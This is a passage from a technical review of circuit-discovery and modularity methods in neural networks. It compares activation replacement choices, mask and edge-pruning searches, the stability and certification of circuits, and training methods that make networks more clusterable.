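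A mask search that replaces removed components with zeros can either keep B, which adds only a constant to the module, or remove B together with other components that push the total up, until the total returns to its usual range. In the second case, the search scores well by compensating for damage it caused, and the resulting balance of deletions does not exist in the full network. Haider and colleagues raise the same worry about replacing activations with their means, since doing this to many activations can also produce an unusual combination.

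Yu and colleagues defend setting omitted components' activations to zero, arguing that the other replacements retain traces of the original input. The corrupted prompt about 1501 still indicates that the sentence concerns a war, that the century is the same and that a number comes next. A patched circuit receives this information from the components it leaves out. Zeroing is therefore the stricter test of whether a part can work alone, while corrupted activations better isolate how the model uses the year.

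Neither zeros nor corrupted activations always give a circuit that matches the full model better. When the task was to repeat earlier text, Conmy and colleagues found that zeros generally gave the closer match. They suggest that zeros may do more to disrupt components that work against the right answer. When the task was to complete a Python function's documentation, corrupted activations gave the closer match. At the same threshold, they produced a circuit with 98 edges and a divergence of 0.67 from the full model, compared with 177 edges and 3.35 for zeros.

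### Turning a mask search into a circuit search

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with subnetwork probing, the mask method that Cao and colleagues had applied to BERT. They made three changes to it:

- They dropped the classification head, so the model has to produce its normal output.
- They trained the mask to minimize the KL divergence from the full model, where the original method trained it to predict the right labels.
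- They applied the mask to activations, so that a mask value of 1 gives the normal activation, 0 gives the corrupted one and 0.5 gives their average.

After the third change, the method no longer finds a subnetwork in the strict sense, because the rest of the model still runs and supplies the corrupted activations.

Conmy and colleagues scored each method by how well it recovered the edges of circuits that researchers had found by hand. The score is the area under a curve that plots correct edges against false ones as the circuit grows. Perfect recovery scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.5, although the cautious way they draw the curve can lower the score.

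| Task | ACDC, corrupted | Mask, corrupted | ACDC, zero | Mask, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.906 | 0.428 |
| Later year | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.701 | 0.163 |
| Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.539 | 0.486 |

When corrupted activations replace the removed parts, ACDC and the mask score within 0.05 of each other on every task. Using zeros instead lowers the mask's score by between 0.34 and 0.64. The choice of replacement therefore matters much more here than whether greedy search or gradient descent selects the parts to remove. ACDC's small lead also depends on the metric. When the searches optimized each task's own score instead of the KL divergence, the mask beat ACDC on the later-year task, 0.812 to 0.461, and on indirect objects, 0.707 to 0.589.

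The hand-made circuits are an imperfect standard. Researchers found them largely by patching, which may favour methods that patch in the same way. The circuits are also incomplete. On the indirect-object task, the hand-made circuit gives the right name a log-probability 3.24 higher than the wrong name, compared with 4.11 for the full model.

Conmy and colleagues also ran the searches on networks with shuffled weights, a control like the random-network masks described earlier. All methods did much better on the trained network. But the mask with zeros, and to some extent the mask with corrupted activations, could still move the shuffled network towards the original model's predictions. Conmy and colleagues take this as a sign that masks are somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist.

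### Masks over edges

A transformer's residual stream is the sum of all earlier outputs, so an experimenter can alter one term of the sum for one reader and leave the other readers alone. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, use this to train a mask with one gate per edge. If y_j is component *j*'s normal output and ỹ_j its output on the corrupted prompt, component *i* receives

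Σ_j [ z_ji · y_j + (1 − z_ji) · ỹ_j ].

The gates z_ji follow the hard concrete distribution during training and become 0 or 1 at the end. A second set of gates can switch off all the edges that leave a component, because it was hard to reach very small circuits with edge gates alone. The method uses a lot of memory because each component receives its own mixture of earlier outputs, so the program has to store every output separately instead of keeping one running sum, as a normal transformer does.

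On a version of the indirect object task with 30 sentence templates, Bhaskar and colleagues compared three methods, each of which removed about 96.6 per cent of the edges. The third, edge attribution patching, estimates the effect of patching every edge at once from gradients. With 200 examples, the results were:

| Method | KL divergence | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours |
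| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 seconds |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes |

Edge Pruning uses gradient descent to adjust all the edges together, whereas ACDC decides on them one at a time and attribution patching ignores how they interact. This may explain Edge Pruning's lead, which was much smaller on tasks with a single template or only two possible answers. Bhaskar and colleagues left subnetwork probing out of the comparison, saying that Conmy and colleagues had found it much worse than ACDC. However, the gap between those two methods was small with corrupted activations, which doesn't support that description.

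Edge Pruning also scaled to CodeLlama-13B, a model with 3.87 million edges. The task was to decide whether expressions such as "(not False) and True" are true or false. With instructions in the prompt, a circuit of 1,041 edges was right 79.25 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for the full model. Despite their similar accuracy, the two gave the same answer on only 90 per cent of the problems.

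### Masks over neurons and over weights

Edge methods usually treat a whole feed-forward layer as one component. Haider and colleagues therefore train gates at several levels, from whole attention and feed-forward blocks down to single neurons. Closing a block's gate closes every gate inside it. They compared their circuits with those from Edge Pruning and DiscoGP. DiscoGP, developed by Yu and colleagues, trains masks over individual weights and edges and replaces what it removes with zeros. The table gives their results for GPT-2. "Neurons removed" refers to the first half of each feed-forward layer.

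| Task and method | Heads removed | Neurons removed | KL divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object: Edge Pruning | 43.1% | 0% | 0.169 | 95.2% |
| Indirect object: DiscoGP | 59.0% | 0% | 6.687 | 93.1% |
| Indirect object: multi-level gates | 76.4% | 73.6% | 0.466 | 95.8% |
| Later year: Edge Pruning | 75.0% | 0% | 0.044 | 97.0% |
| Later year: DiscoGP | 70.8% | 16.7% | 2.812 | 61.5% |
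| Later year: multi-level gates | 93.8% | 90.9% | 0.048 | 99.2% |

The multi-level gates removed most of the neurons with little or no loss of accuracy, so a circuit made up of whole layers can include much that is unnecessary for the task. But the divergence on indirect objects was larger than with Edge Pruning. Haider and colleagues' method used between a third and an eleventh of the memory of the other methods, because it had no edges to track.

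On the indirect-object task, DiscoGP's circuit was right 93 per cent of the time, but its predictions were very different from the full model's. It gave the right name a log-probability 8.75 units higher than the wrong name, compared with 3.62 for Edge Pruning. DiscoGP's training rewards a circuit for giving the full model's top answer and ignores the probabilities of other words, so the large divergence is partly to be expected. The circuit may be good at identifying indirect objects, but it is weak evidence of how GPT-2 does so.

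### Running a patched circuit alone

Yu and colleagues make the opposite complaint about patching. They report that when they kept only the circuits earlier researchers had found by patching and set everything else to zero, performance fell to near-random levels. García-Carrasco and colleagues likewise call the result of deleting everything outside such a circuit disastrous.

These failures show that the circuits can't do the task alone, but the circuits may still carry the information that distinguishes one prompt from the other. A patched circuit relies on the excluded components for constants, grammar and anything else that both prompts share, so deleting them would likely break it even if the circuit describes the mechanism correctly.

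A search can avoid the problem by using the same replacement as the final test. García-Carrasco and colleagues work backwards through GPT-2 Small, much as ACDC does, but they replace whole components with zeros or averages. They then permanently delete the components whose replacement makes little difference. The remaining model performs its task without further training and has up to 82.77 per cent fewer parameters.

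Yu and colleagues also found that the full model still performed adequately after they removed the circuits identified by patching. Those circuits must therefore have left out components that can also do the task, whether these contribute in normal operation or act as backups.

### Pruning without testing the effect on the answer

All the masks so far are trained using the model's output. Faster pruning methods give each component a score and delete the lowest-scoring ones. In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) compared one such method, FLAP, with path patching. FLAP scores attention heads from the sizes of their weights and the statistics of their activations. Path patching is a form of activation patching that changes what one component sends to a chosen later one.

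In GPT-2 Small, the circuits found by path patching were at least 48 per cent smaller on every task than FLAP circuits with matching performance. FLAP often removed heads that matter only for the task being studied, because its score does not measure whether a head affects the answer. A head that is active on every prompt can therefore score higher than one that activates only when a name appears twice.

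Andersen and colleagues therefore built a contrastive version that scores each head by how much its activations differ between the normal and corrupted prompts. The table gives results for GPT-2 Small, which has 144 heads. Path patching kept 21 heads for indirect objects, 8 for later years and 22 for repeated text. "Performance" is the share of the full model's preference for the right answer that remains when the heads that were not kept take their activations from the corrupted prompts.

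| Task and method | Heads kept | Path-patching heads among them | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object: path patching | 21 | 21 of 21 | 97% |
| Indirect object: FLAP | 49 | 17 of 21 | 94% |
| Indirect object: contrastive | 22 | 16 of 21 | 67% |
| Later year: path patching | 8 | 8 of 8 | 80% |
| Later year: FLAP | 16 | 3 of 8 | 8% |
| Later year: contrastive | 31 | 7 of 8 | 69% |
| Repeated text: path patching | 22 | 22 of 22 | 93% |
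| Repeated text: FLAP | 9 | 3 of 22 | 49% |
| Repeated text: contrastive | 45 | 20 of 22 | 89% |

The contrastive score finds most of the right heads, but often selects many others too. For indirect objects, its circuit was almost the same size as the one from path patching and contained three quarters of the same heads, but performed 30 points worse. Missing a few heads can evidently reduce performance a lot.

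These results don't show that learned masks also miss critical heads, because FLAP selects what to prune without measuring the effect on the output. The comparison also treats the path-patching circuit as the ground truth. For Python documentation, the contrastive circuit, with 52 heads, performed slightly better than the 46-head path-patching circuit while sharing only 72 per cent of its heads, so path patching doesn't identify the only circuit that performs well.

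Andersen and colleagues' method, Accelerated Path Patching, prunes first and then runs path patching only on the heads that FLAP or its contrastive version keeps. This cuts the running time by 60 to 93 per cent, but doesn't always recover the same circuit. For indirect objects in GPT-2 Large, path patching found 193 heads and the accelerated version found 92, and performance fell from 93 to 68 per cent.

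### Models whose true circuit is known

The Tracr compiler turns a written program into the weights of a small transformer, so researchers know which connections the program uses. Conmy and colleagues tested two such models. One outputs the fraction of symbols so far that are *x*, and the other reverses a list. Their true circuits have 10 and 15 edges.

ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when activations were replaced with zeros, but its scores fell to 0.679 and 0.200 when they were replaced with corrupted activations. The adapted mask scored 0.829 and 0.801 with zeros, and 0.525 and 0.193 with corrupted activations. Edge Pruning also recovered both circuits perfectly with zeros.

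This reverses the result for GPT-2, probably because compiled models are so simple. Their unused parts may contribute nothing in normal operation, in which case zeroing them changes nothing. Substituting corrupted activations can miss components that depend only on a symbol's position, because they give the same output on any list of the same length. Conmy and colleagues had to scramble the position signals in the corrupted inputs because the search otherwise missed every such component.

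They built a third model to test redundancy. Two heads each output 1, and a later layer computes

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y),

which equals 1 if either head is on. Removing one head leaves the answer at 1, and only removing both changes it to 0. ACDC therefore dropped the first head it tested and kept the other. The adapted mask also found only one of the two heads, along with some unnecessary parts. As with the duplicated adder, a search that rewards small circuits tends to drop the backup, whichever replacement it uses.

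These models have at most three layers, and their clean design may make the search easier than in a trained network. They can expose a method's mistakes, but a method that achieves perfect recovery on them may still fail on GPT-2.

### Sufficiency, necessity and normal operation

The best evidence that part of a network is sufficient for a task is that it performs the task when everything else is set to zero. Trained weight masks, DiscoGP and the method of García-Carrasco and colleagues all aim for this. A weight mask also needs a control on a random network to show that the search for the mask did not create the ability. Testing a circuit with corrupted activations supports a narrower claim, that the circuit is sufficient to tell the prompts apart when the rest of the model supplies what they have in common.

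Yu and colleagues train DiscoGP to find circuits that are necessary, meaning that the model can only guess without them. This makes the search less likely to overlook backup components, but it also favors removals that damage the model, as with the masks that disrupted GPT-2's facts. Replacing the removed activations with corrupted ones is safer here, because a failure is then less likely to come from an abnormal state.

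To test whether the edges of a finished circuit were necessary, Bhaskar and colleagues removed each one individually from the circuit and, separately, from the full model. Every edge that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit, and the two effects were almost proportional. Some edges mattered only to the circuit, perhaps because the full model has backups for them. The check covers only edges that the circuit kept, so it cannot reveal necessary edges that the search missed.

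Claims about how a model normally operates need the most support. Corrupted activations and a low KL divergence are the best starting point, but Bhaskar and colleagues warn that even a circuit that reproduces the model's output perfectly can misrepresent its computation, so researchers also have to examine the model with nothing replaced. Conmy and colleagues did this for GPT-2 Small's completion of "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". The circuit that ACDC found implied that two middle-layer heads read the name and two later heads collect the result at the word "is". In an ordinary run, the middle heads did attend to the name and the later heads to "is".

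A similar check for the year task would replace the activations that carry "17" with those from a prompt about 1562. If the circuit is right, the model should start to favour endings above 62. Measuring the circuit's accuracy in isolation, or checking that the model fails when it is deleted, would not test so specific a prediction.

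## Whether a repeated search finds the same modules

Conmy and colleagues built a model in which either of two attention heads could produce the answer, and their search dropped whichever head it tested first. Testing the heads in the opposite order would have given a different circuit, and both circuits would have worked. An unstable search can therefore still give correct answers, and what the instability means depends on what the researchers changed between searches:

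- With another random seed for the search, the network, data and settings stay the same. Any difference comes from chance within the search or from several solutions that score about equally well.
- With another sample of data, the module may also change because it fits peculiarities of the examples.
- With another defensible method or setting, the searches may be answering slightly different questions.
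- With another trained network, the weights themselves differ, so the comparison concerns what training tends to produce.

### Repeating a mask search

Csordás and colleagues checked their mask search by repeating it on the same frozen weights. They trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, chose ten random pairs of classes for each network, and trained two masks for each pair. They expected masks for two classes to keep fewer weights than masks for nine, which might make them less stable. The two masks for each pair had an average IoU of 0.93 over the 100 comparisons.

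How far this is above chance depends on the size of the masks. Two random masks that each keep a share *k* of the weights have an IoU of about k/(2 − k), which is 0.05 if they keep a tenth of the weights and 0.82 if they keep nine tenths.

The networks in this test had no dropout, so they may have contained few redundant copies for searches with different seeds to find. Both searches also start with a keep probability of 0.9 for every weight, so they may settle on the same module even if others would work. In the scrambled-digit experiment, changing the starting probabilities changed which weights the masks kept. A harder test would repeat the check with different starting probabilities on the oversized addition networks, which may contain alternative pathways.

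Masks from repeated searches for the same subtask also provide a baseline for comparing different subtasks. Lepori and colleagues found little overlap between the masks for two subtasks in one network, but this would be evidence that the subtasks use separate weights only if repeated masks for the same subtask overlapped much more.

### Repeating a clustering

Clustering a weight graph also involves chance, because k-means usually starts from randomly chosen centres. The n-cut measures how well separated the groups are, but not whether another run would return the same groups. In the four-neuron graph with equal links, dividing the neurons into {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *d*} gives the same n-cut of 1 as dividing them into {*a*, *d*} and {*b*, *c*}, and the weights give no reason to prefer either division.

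A trained network is unlikely to have exact ties, but it may have many divisions with almost the same n-cut, especially when most of a group's connections lead outside it. Researchers therefore need to compare the groups themselves across runs, as Wang did for GPT-2's attention heads.

### Changing the data

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. They used a version of edge attribution patching that scores every edge on each prompt, averages each edge's scores across prompts, and keeps the edges with the highest averages. They repeated the search on GPT-2 Small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, using tasks that test indirect object identification, prediction of later years, and subject-verb agreement.

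The researchers varied the data by bootstrap resampling, generating new datasets, and paraphrasing the prompts. Bootstrap resampling draws a new dataset from the original examples with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. In the table, "circuit error" is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| Change to the data | Average IoU | Circuit error |
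|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Newly generated datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

The bootstrap result is surprising because resampled datasets share many examples, while newly generated ones may share few or none. Méloux and colleagues suggest that resampling mimics having less data. The rows are also not fully comparable, since the agreement task had no paraphrases.

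They trace part of the instability to the scores. Even when they measured an edge's effect exactly, by patching, the effect's standard deviation across prompts was often about half its average. With the faster gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

Large variation between prompts does not by itself make the average unreliable. If the standard deviation equals the average, the standard error over 100 independent prompts is only 10 per cent of the average. Every search would still select an edge far above the cut-off, but an edge near it could be selected in one search and left out of another. Suppose every search finds the same 12 important edges, then fills the remaining 8 places at random from 40 edges with nearly equal scores. Two such circuits would share, on average, about 13.6 of their 20 edges, an IoU of only about 0.5, even though both contain all the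 important edges.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average IoU over at least 100 bootstrap samples and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. A single threshold may be too crude. They acknowledge that their measure counts all edges equally and could hide a stable core.

### What a certified circuit guarantees

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to keep only the parts of a circuit that survive small changes to the data. Their method can be combined with any search algorithm:

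1. Make many smaller datasets by deleting each example with probability p. They used 1,000 of these datasets.
2. Run the same search on each one.
3. Keep a component if the evidence shows, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that the search includes it with a probability above a threshold τ.
4. Reject a component if the search excludes it that consistently, and abstain on the rest. Components in either group stay out of the certified circuit.

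The guarantee covers up to *r* edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example:

r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋.

The brackets mean rounding down. The formula works because an edit can affect the search only if the edited example is not deleted. All *r* edited examples are deleted with probability pʳ, so the edits can change a component's probability of inclusion by at most 1 − pʳ. If that probability starts above τ, it stays above one half as long as pʳ is at least 1.5 − τ.

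For images, Anani and colleagues normally set p to 0.6 and τ to 0.95, which gives log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17, so the guarantee covers only one edit. Covering five edits at the same threshold would require deleting about 89 per cent of the examples each time, and the search may work badly with so little data. Larger datasets allow more deletion, and Anani and colleagues report guarantees for up to 59 edits.

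They state that a certified decision stays the same after these edits, but the formula guarantees only that most searches on the edited data would still include a certified component. A new certification might not return the same circuit. Suppose a search always includes a neuron unless the dataset contains one particular photograph. If one edit adds that photograph, the search includes the neuron only when the photograph is deleted, which happens 60 per cent of the time. That is still a majority, but it is below the 95 per cent needed for certification, so the procedure would abstain.

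The guarantee also holds only for the same network, search algorithm and settings, and it doesn't cover an entirely new dataset. It doesn't show that a component does anything useful, because an algorithm that always returned the same ten neurons would satisfy the guarantee with any data.

The experiments provide separate evidence that certification helps. In GPT-2 Small, certified and ordinary circuits were both 100 per cent accurate, but the certified ones had 58 per cent fewer edges on the indirect-object task and 75 per cent fewer on the later-year task. When Anani and colleagues repeated the search for image classes on a different kind of photograph, the certified circuits from the two searches usually overlapped more than the ordinary ones did.

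The accuracy gains on images are harder to interpret. On one set of difficult photographs, the full ResNet-101 had an accuracy of 7 per cent and the certified circuits 94 per cent. But each circuit was built for one class and tested only on images of that class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100 per cent on crocodiles. The score therefore shows that a circuit favours its class, but not that it reproduces the network's behaviour.

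### Changing the method

Circuits can differ far more when the method changes. Méloux and colleagues ran seven variants of edge attribution patching on the instruction-tuned Llama model and measured each circuit's overlap with the most typical of the seven. The lowest IoU was 0.071 on the indirect-object task and 0.086 on the later-year task.

These figures come from very small circuits. The 0.071 for indirect objects means that circuits of nine and six edges shared one edge. All seven circuits for this task disagreed with the full model on at least 69 per cent of prompts, so they were poor explanations of it. The later-year result is stronger evidence, because its circuits of 10 and 28 edges both agreed with the model on about 80 per cent of prompts but shared only three edges.

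In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asks whether such differences would change what an auditor reports. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how their systems work, and circuits could serve as evidence. Mahale varied seven choices, including the scoring method, the replacement for removed activations, the measure of success and the prompts. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about whether early, middle or late layers dominate and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed.

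The flip rate is the probability that two randomly chosen analyses lead to different statements. If N analyses produce statement *c* a total of n_c times, it is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

For example, if six of ten analyses point to early layers and four to late ones, the flip rate is 1 − (30 + 12)/90 = 0.53.

Mahale tried 15,840 combinations on GPT-2 Small's indirect-object task, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit that met the selection rule. The flip rate was 0.73. The most common statement, supported by 41 per cent of the circuits, was that the behaviour depends on early layers. The next, supported by 28 per cent, was that it depends on late layers. Mahale proposes that a statement should be recorded only if nearly all defensible analyses support it. No statement came close to 80 per cent, the most lenient threshold.

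Much of this disagreement comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. This variation also lowers the average IoU of 0.14, since a circuit of 10 edges and one of 10,000 cannot have an IoU above 0.001. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell to 0.2746, while random circuits of matching sizes had a rate of 0.4230. On average, the discovered circuits therefore lead to more consistent statements than random ones.

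This average combines opposite results for small and large circuits. With 10 edges, the flip rate was 0.45 for discovered circuits and 0.73 for random ones. With 1,000 edges, it was 0.51 for discovered circuits and 0 for random ones. A random set that large touches every component and always produces the same statement, so a consistent statement can come from a meaningless circuit.

Fixing the measure of success reduced the overall flip rate most, from 0.73 to 0.59. Fixing the seed, which selects the prompts, made almost no difference. The choice of prompts could still matter, because variation in the other six choices could have hidden its effect.

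Some of Mahale's variation is also legitimate. Replacing activations with zeros measures a different effect from replacing them with corrupted ones, so the two methods can identify different edges and both be correct. This is still a practical problem for an auditor, because the choice of method changes the report.

### One mechanism, several mechanisms or noise

When searches return different edges, there are three main explanations. The searches may describe a single mechanism in different ways, the network may contain several mechanisms that are each sufficient, or the differences may be noise from edges near the selection threshold. All three can be true of the same network.

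It is well established that a small network can have several valid explanations. Makou and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues that enumerated the possible explanations of networks trained on simple logical functions. The study found several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of each circuit, and more valid explanations as the networks grew. This is called non-identifiability, which means that even unlimited data could not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues caution that unstable circuits are consistent with non-identifiability but do not prove it, because better estimates might remove some of the instability.

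Makou and colleagues found good evidence of noise near the threshold in their copying experiments. They extracted three circuits for each range of word frequency, using fresh words and sequences each time but the same algorithm and settings. The average IoU between circuits from the same range fell from 0.80 in their smallest model to 0.39 in the largest. It was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower between circuits from different ranges, so most of the variation came from repeating the search.

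Between 87 and 93 per cent of the edges unique to one frequency range appeared in only one of the three extractions. A different scoring method ranked most of these edges near or below the cut-off. By contrast, 57 to 82 per cent of the edges shared by all ranges appeared in all three extractions.

The circuits also worked on each other's data. When Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on another sample from the same frequency range, it was 0.99 to 1.02 times as accurate as on its own sample. In the four larger models, replacing the internal activations for rare words with those for common ones, or the reverse, shifted the answer as expected at least 94 per cent of the time.

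To check that their tests could detect different mechanisms, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A symbol in the prompt determined whether the network should copy from the prompt or use a memorized table. Circuits for the same rule had an IoU of 0.79, while circuits for different rules had an IoU of 0.21, close to the 0.14 expected from their sizes. The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

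This control concerns mechanisms that do different things. Two complete copies of one mechanism would pass every transfer test, because either copy would work on any input. The removal tests are more informative about such copies. When Makou and colleagues removed any one of the 75 circuits by giving its edges corrupted activations, accuracy fell to 0.44 per cent or less. A model with a complete second copy should usually have kept working, although the corrupted activations could have interfered with that copy. The circuits more likely share a necessary core and differ in the optional connections around it.

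Mahale argues against a single mechanism because the circuits for indirect objects succeed on different prompts. Cohen's kappa measures how much two circuits agree beyond chance about which prompts they get right:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It was only 0.015 overall and never exceeded 0.047 at any circuit size. But the smallest circuits were right only 51 per cent of the time, so they barely performed the task and are weak evidence of how the model performs it. The largest were right 95 per cent of the time, and their few errors could differ because each circuit lacks different minor edges.

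The same calculation also weakens one of Makou and colleagues' arguments. In their four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93 per cent of examples. Average accuracy in those models was 88 to 96 per cent, and circuits that accurate would agree on about 79 to 92 per cent of examples even if their errors were unrelated. Agreement on individual answers therefore cannot settle the dispute. The transfer and replacement tests support a shared mechanism for copying, but Makou and colleagues varied only the data, while Mahale also varied the method.

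A different method can also find different edges because it works worse. In Makou and colleagues' four larger models, the ACDC circuits were right at least 88 per cent of the time, while equally small gradient-based circuits were right at most 15 per cent of the time. Before treating two circuits as rival explanations, researchers need to confirm that both perform the task using only the selected edges, because keeping every outgoing connection from the selected components raised the accuracy of the shared core by 22 to 85 percentage points.

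Suppose two circuits, A and B, both pass. The following tests would help separate the explanations:

- If the differences are threshold noise, larger datasets should make the circuits more alike, and the edges that most searches select should work almost as well as either circuit.
- If A and B describe one mechanism, removing the edges they share should stop the full model, and swapping their intermediate results should have the effect that the mechanism predicts.
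- If A and B are separate mechanisms, the model should survive the removal of either one but fail when both are gone.

Makou and colleagues' results pass the second part of the first test, because the edges found for most frequency ranges worked almost as well as the full circuits.

None of this shows that weight masks are unstable in the same way. The masks of Csordás and colleagues were much more alike than most of these circuits, but they came from the same data and settings, and each covered many individual weights. Repeating a mask search with resampled data, several penalties and different starting probabilities would allow a fairer comparison.

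### Training the network again

Researchers have to compare separately trained networks by what their parts do, not weight by weight, because the hidden neurons in a layer can be reordered, along with their connections, without changing the function the network computes. Neuron 12 in one network may correspond to neuron 300 in another, or to none, so the masks for the same task could have an IoU near zero even if the networks work identically.

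Makou and colleagues trained ten transformers, differing only in their random seeds, on their two-rule task, and seven learned both rules. In six of the seven, disabling the attention heads in three of the four layers impaired copying but spared the memorized table, while disabling the feed-forward parts of those layers did the reverse. The architecture probably helped this double dissociation recur, since attention is the only route by which information can move between positions in the prompt. The seventh network may still have separated the rules in some other way, because the researchers tested only this division.

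## What makes a network more modular

Makou and colleagues varied only the random seed between their trained networks. To find out what causes modularity, other researchers vary the task, the penalty on connections, the starting weights or the maximum number of weights.

### Task structure

Networks might become modular because their tasks have parts that can vary separately. In simulated evolution, Kashtan and Alon (2005) showed that "modularly varying goals", which change over time but keep the same subgoals, can promote modular networks, according to *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*. For example, a network might have to detect one shape on the left and another on the right, with the goal alternating between requiring both shapes and requiring either one. A network with a separate detector for each side only needs to change how it combines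 their results after each switch. Ordinary training keeps one goal throughout, so it doesn't favor modularity in this way.

A fixed task can still have parts that a network could process in parallel. Filan and colleagues trained some networks to add two side-by-side digits and others to name a repeated digit. Even before pruning, the addition networks were more modular compared with their shuffles than the naming networks were. The addition networks had an average n-cut, which is lower in more modular networks, of 9.87, against 10.31 for their shuffles. The naming networks had 10.04, against 10.10.

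For convolutional networks, they put the two images in separate input channels, because these networks tend to discard information about position within a channel. The effect was much smaller. With clothing images, three of the five unpruned addition networks had a lower n-cut than all 50 of their shuffles, but the average difference was only 0.04. None of the unpruned naming networks did, nor did any pruned network trained on either task.

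Task difficulty could explain part of these differences. The fully connected networks named repeated digits with about 99 per cent accuracy, but added different digits with only 92 per cent accuracy. Testing an equally difficult task that doesn't divide into two halves would help separate the two explanations.

The largest effect came from a task with many reusable parts. A network took two numbers, *x* and *y*, and had to compute 512 polynomials, each the sum of a different selection from nine terms such as *x*², *xy* and *x*²*y*². Every term other than the constant appears in 256 of the polynomials, so a network can save work by computing each term once. After pruning, the average n-cut was 8.01, against 9.30 for the shuffles. This gap is about four times the gap for ordinary digits, although the comparison is imperfect because the polynomial network has far fewer inputs and far more outputs.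 Networks that memorized random noise also became relatively clusterable, so task structure is not the only cause.

### A cost on connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) found that selection for lower connection costs can also make evolved networks modular. Selection tends to remove connections between parts that work independently, because these connections add to the total cost but bring little benefit. Filan and colleagues cite this work as a reason for pruning their networks.

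Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, made the cost depend on distance. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives every neuron a position in space. If *u* and *v* are the horizontal positions of two connected neurons, as fractions of the network's width, the length of their connection is

d = A · |u − v| + y,

where *y* is the distance between layers and *A* sets how much sideways distance matters. Training then minimizes

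prediction loss + λ · (Σ d·|w| + Σ y·|b|),

where *w* stands for the weights and *b* for the biases. With A = 0, this is an ordinary L1 penalty. With the values used for their formula experiments, A = 2 and y = 0.1, a connection straight ahead has a length of 0.1 and one across the full width has a length of 2.1. The same weight is therefore 21 times as expensive in the second position.

Gradient descent can leave two strongly connected neurons stuck far apart. Every 200 steps, the program therefore looks for pairs of neurons in the same layer whose positions it can swap to lower the total penalty. Each neuron keeps its connections, so a swap changes neither the network's function nor its n-cut. Any effect on clusterability has to come from later training, when different connections have low penalties.

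Liu and colleagues tested the method on formulas with a known structure. One network had to compute

y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄) and y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³,

which have no inputs in common. It split into two parallel parts, one for each output. Another network computed the distance √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²). In its third hidden layer, only one neuron remained active, and its value closely tracked the sum under the square root. The method can therefore produce both parallel parts and a recognizable intermediate step.

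The evidence that distance matters is weaker. On one regression problem, an L1 penalty alone made the network sparse but not modular, while the full method produced two clear modules. But Liu and colleagues judged modularity from drawings of the networks, which look tidier when connected neurons are close together, even if the graph is no easier to divide. Measuring the n-cut would avoid this problem.

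Parts that look separate can also depend on one another. A network trained to add numbers and return the remainder after division by 59 developed three parallel parts, and removing any one of them lowered accuracy from 100 per cent to between 15 and 34 per cent. Liu and colleagues compare this to voting, because all three parts contribute to the same answer. The parts are structural modules, but they do not divide addition into subtasks.

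Accuracy barely changed on most classification tasks, falling from 98.5 to 98.0 per cent on handwritten digits. Performance worsened more on the formulas, where the error rose by a factor of 1.3 to 11 but remained small in absolute terms.

### Training directly for clusterability

Filan and colleagues also tried to lower the n-cut directly. Their regularizer uses the eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian, the matrix that spectral clustering relies on. A small second eigenvalue means that the graph divides easily into two groups, and a small *k*th eigenvalue means the same for *k* groups. In the earlier four-neuron example, the second eigenvalue and the n-cut were both 0.18.

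The regularizer adds the second, third and fourth eigenvalues to the loss. To lower an eigenvalue, gradient descent mainly strengthens connections between neurons whose entries in the eigenvector have the same sign and weakens those between neurons whose entries have opposite signs. These signs indicate the groups, so this separates the groups.

They trained ten small networks with the regularizer and ten without it, using digits reduced to 7 by 7 pixels.

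| Training | N-cut | Shuffled n-cut | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Ordinary, pruned | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Regularized | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| Regularized, pruned | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

Before pruning, the regularizer lowered the n-cut without reducing accuracy, but it lowered the n-cut of the shuffled networks even more. Much of the gain may therefore have come from making the weights more uneven in size. After pruning, the networks were more clusterable than their shuffled versions, but the regularizer reduced accuracy by 3.8 percentage points. This raised the share of wrong answers from 6.6 to 10.4 per cent, though Filan and colleagues describe the loss as small.

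Clusterable initialization is cheaper because it changes only the starting weights. It randomly gives each hidden neuron one of ten tags, multiplies the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and multiplies the weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. About a tenth of the connections join neurons with the same tag, so the average size of the weights stays the same:

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 1.

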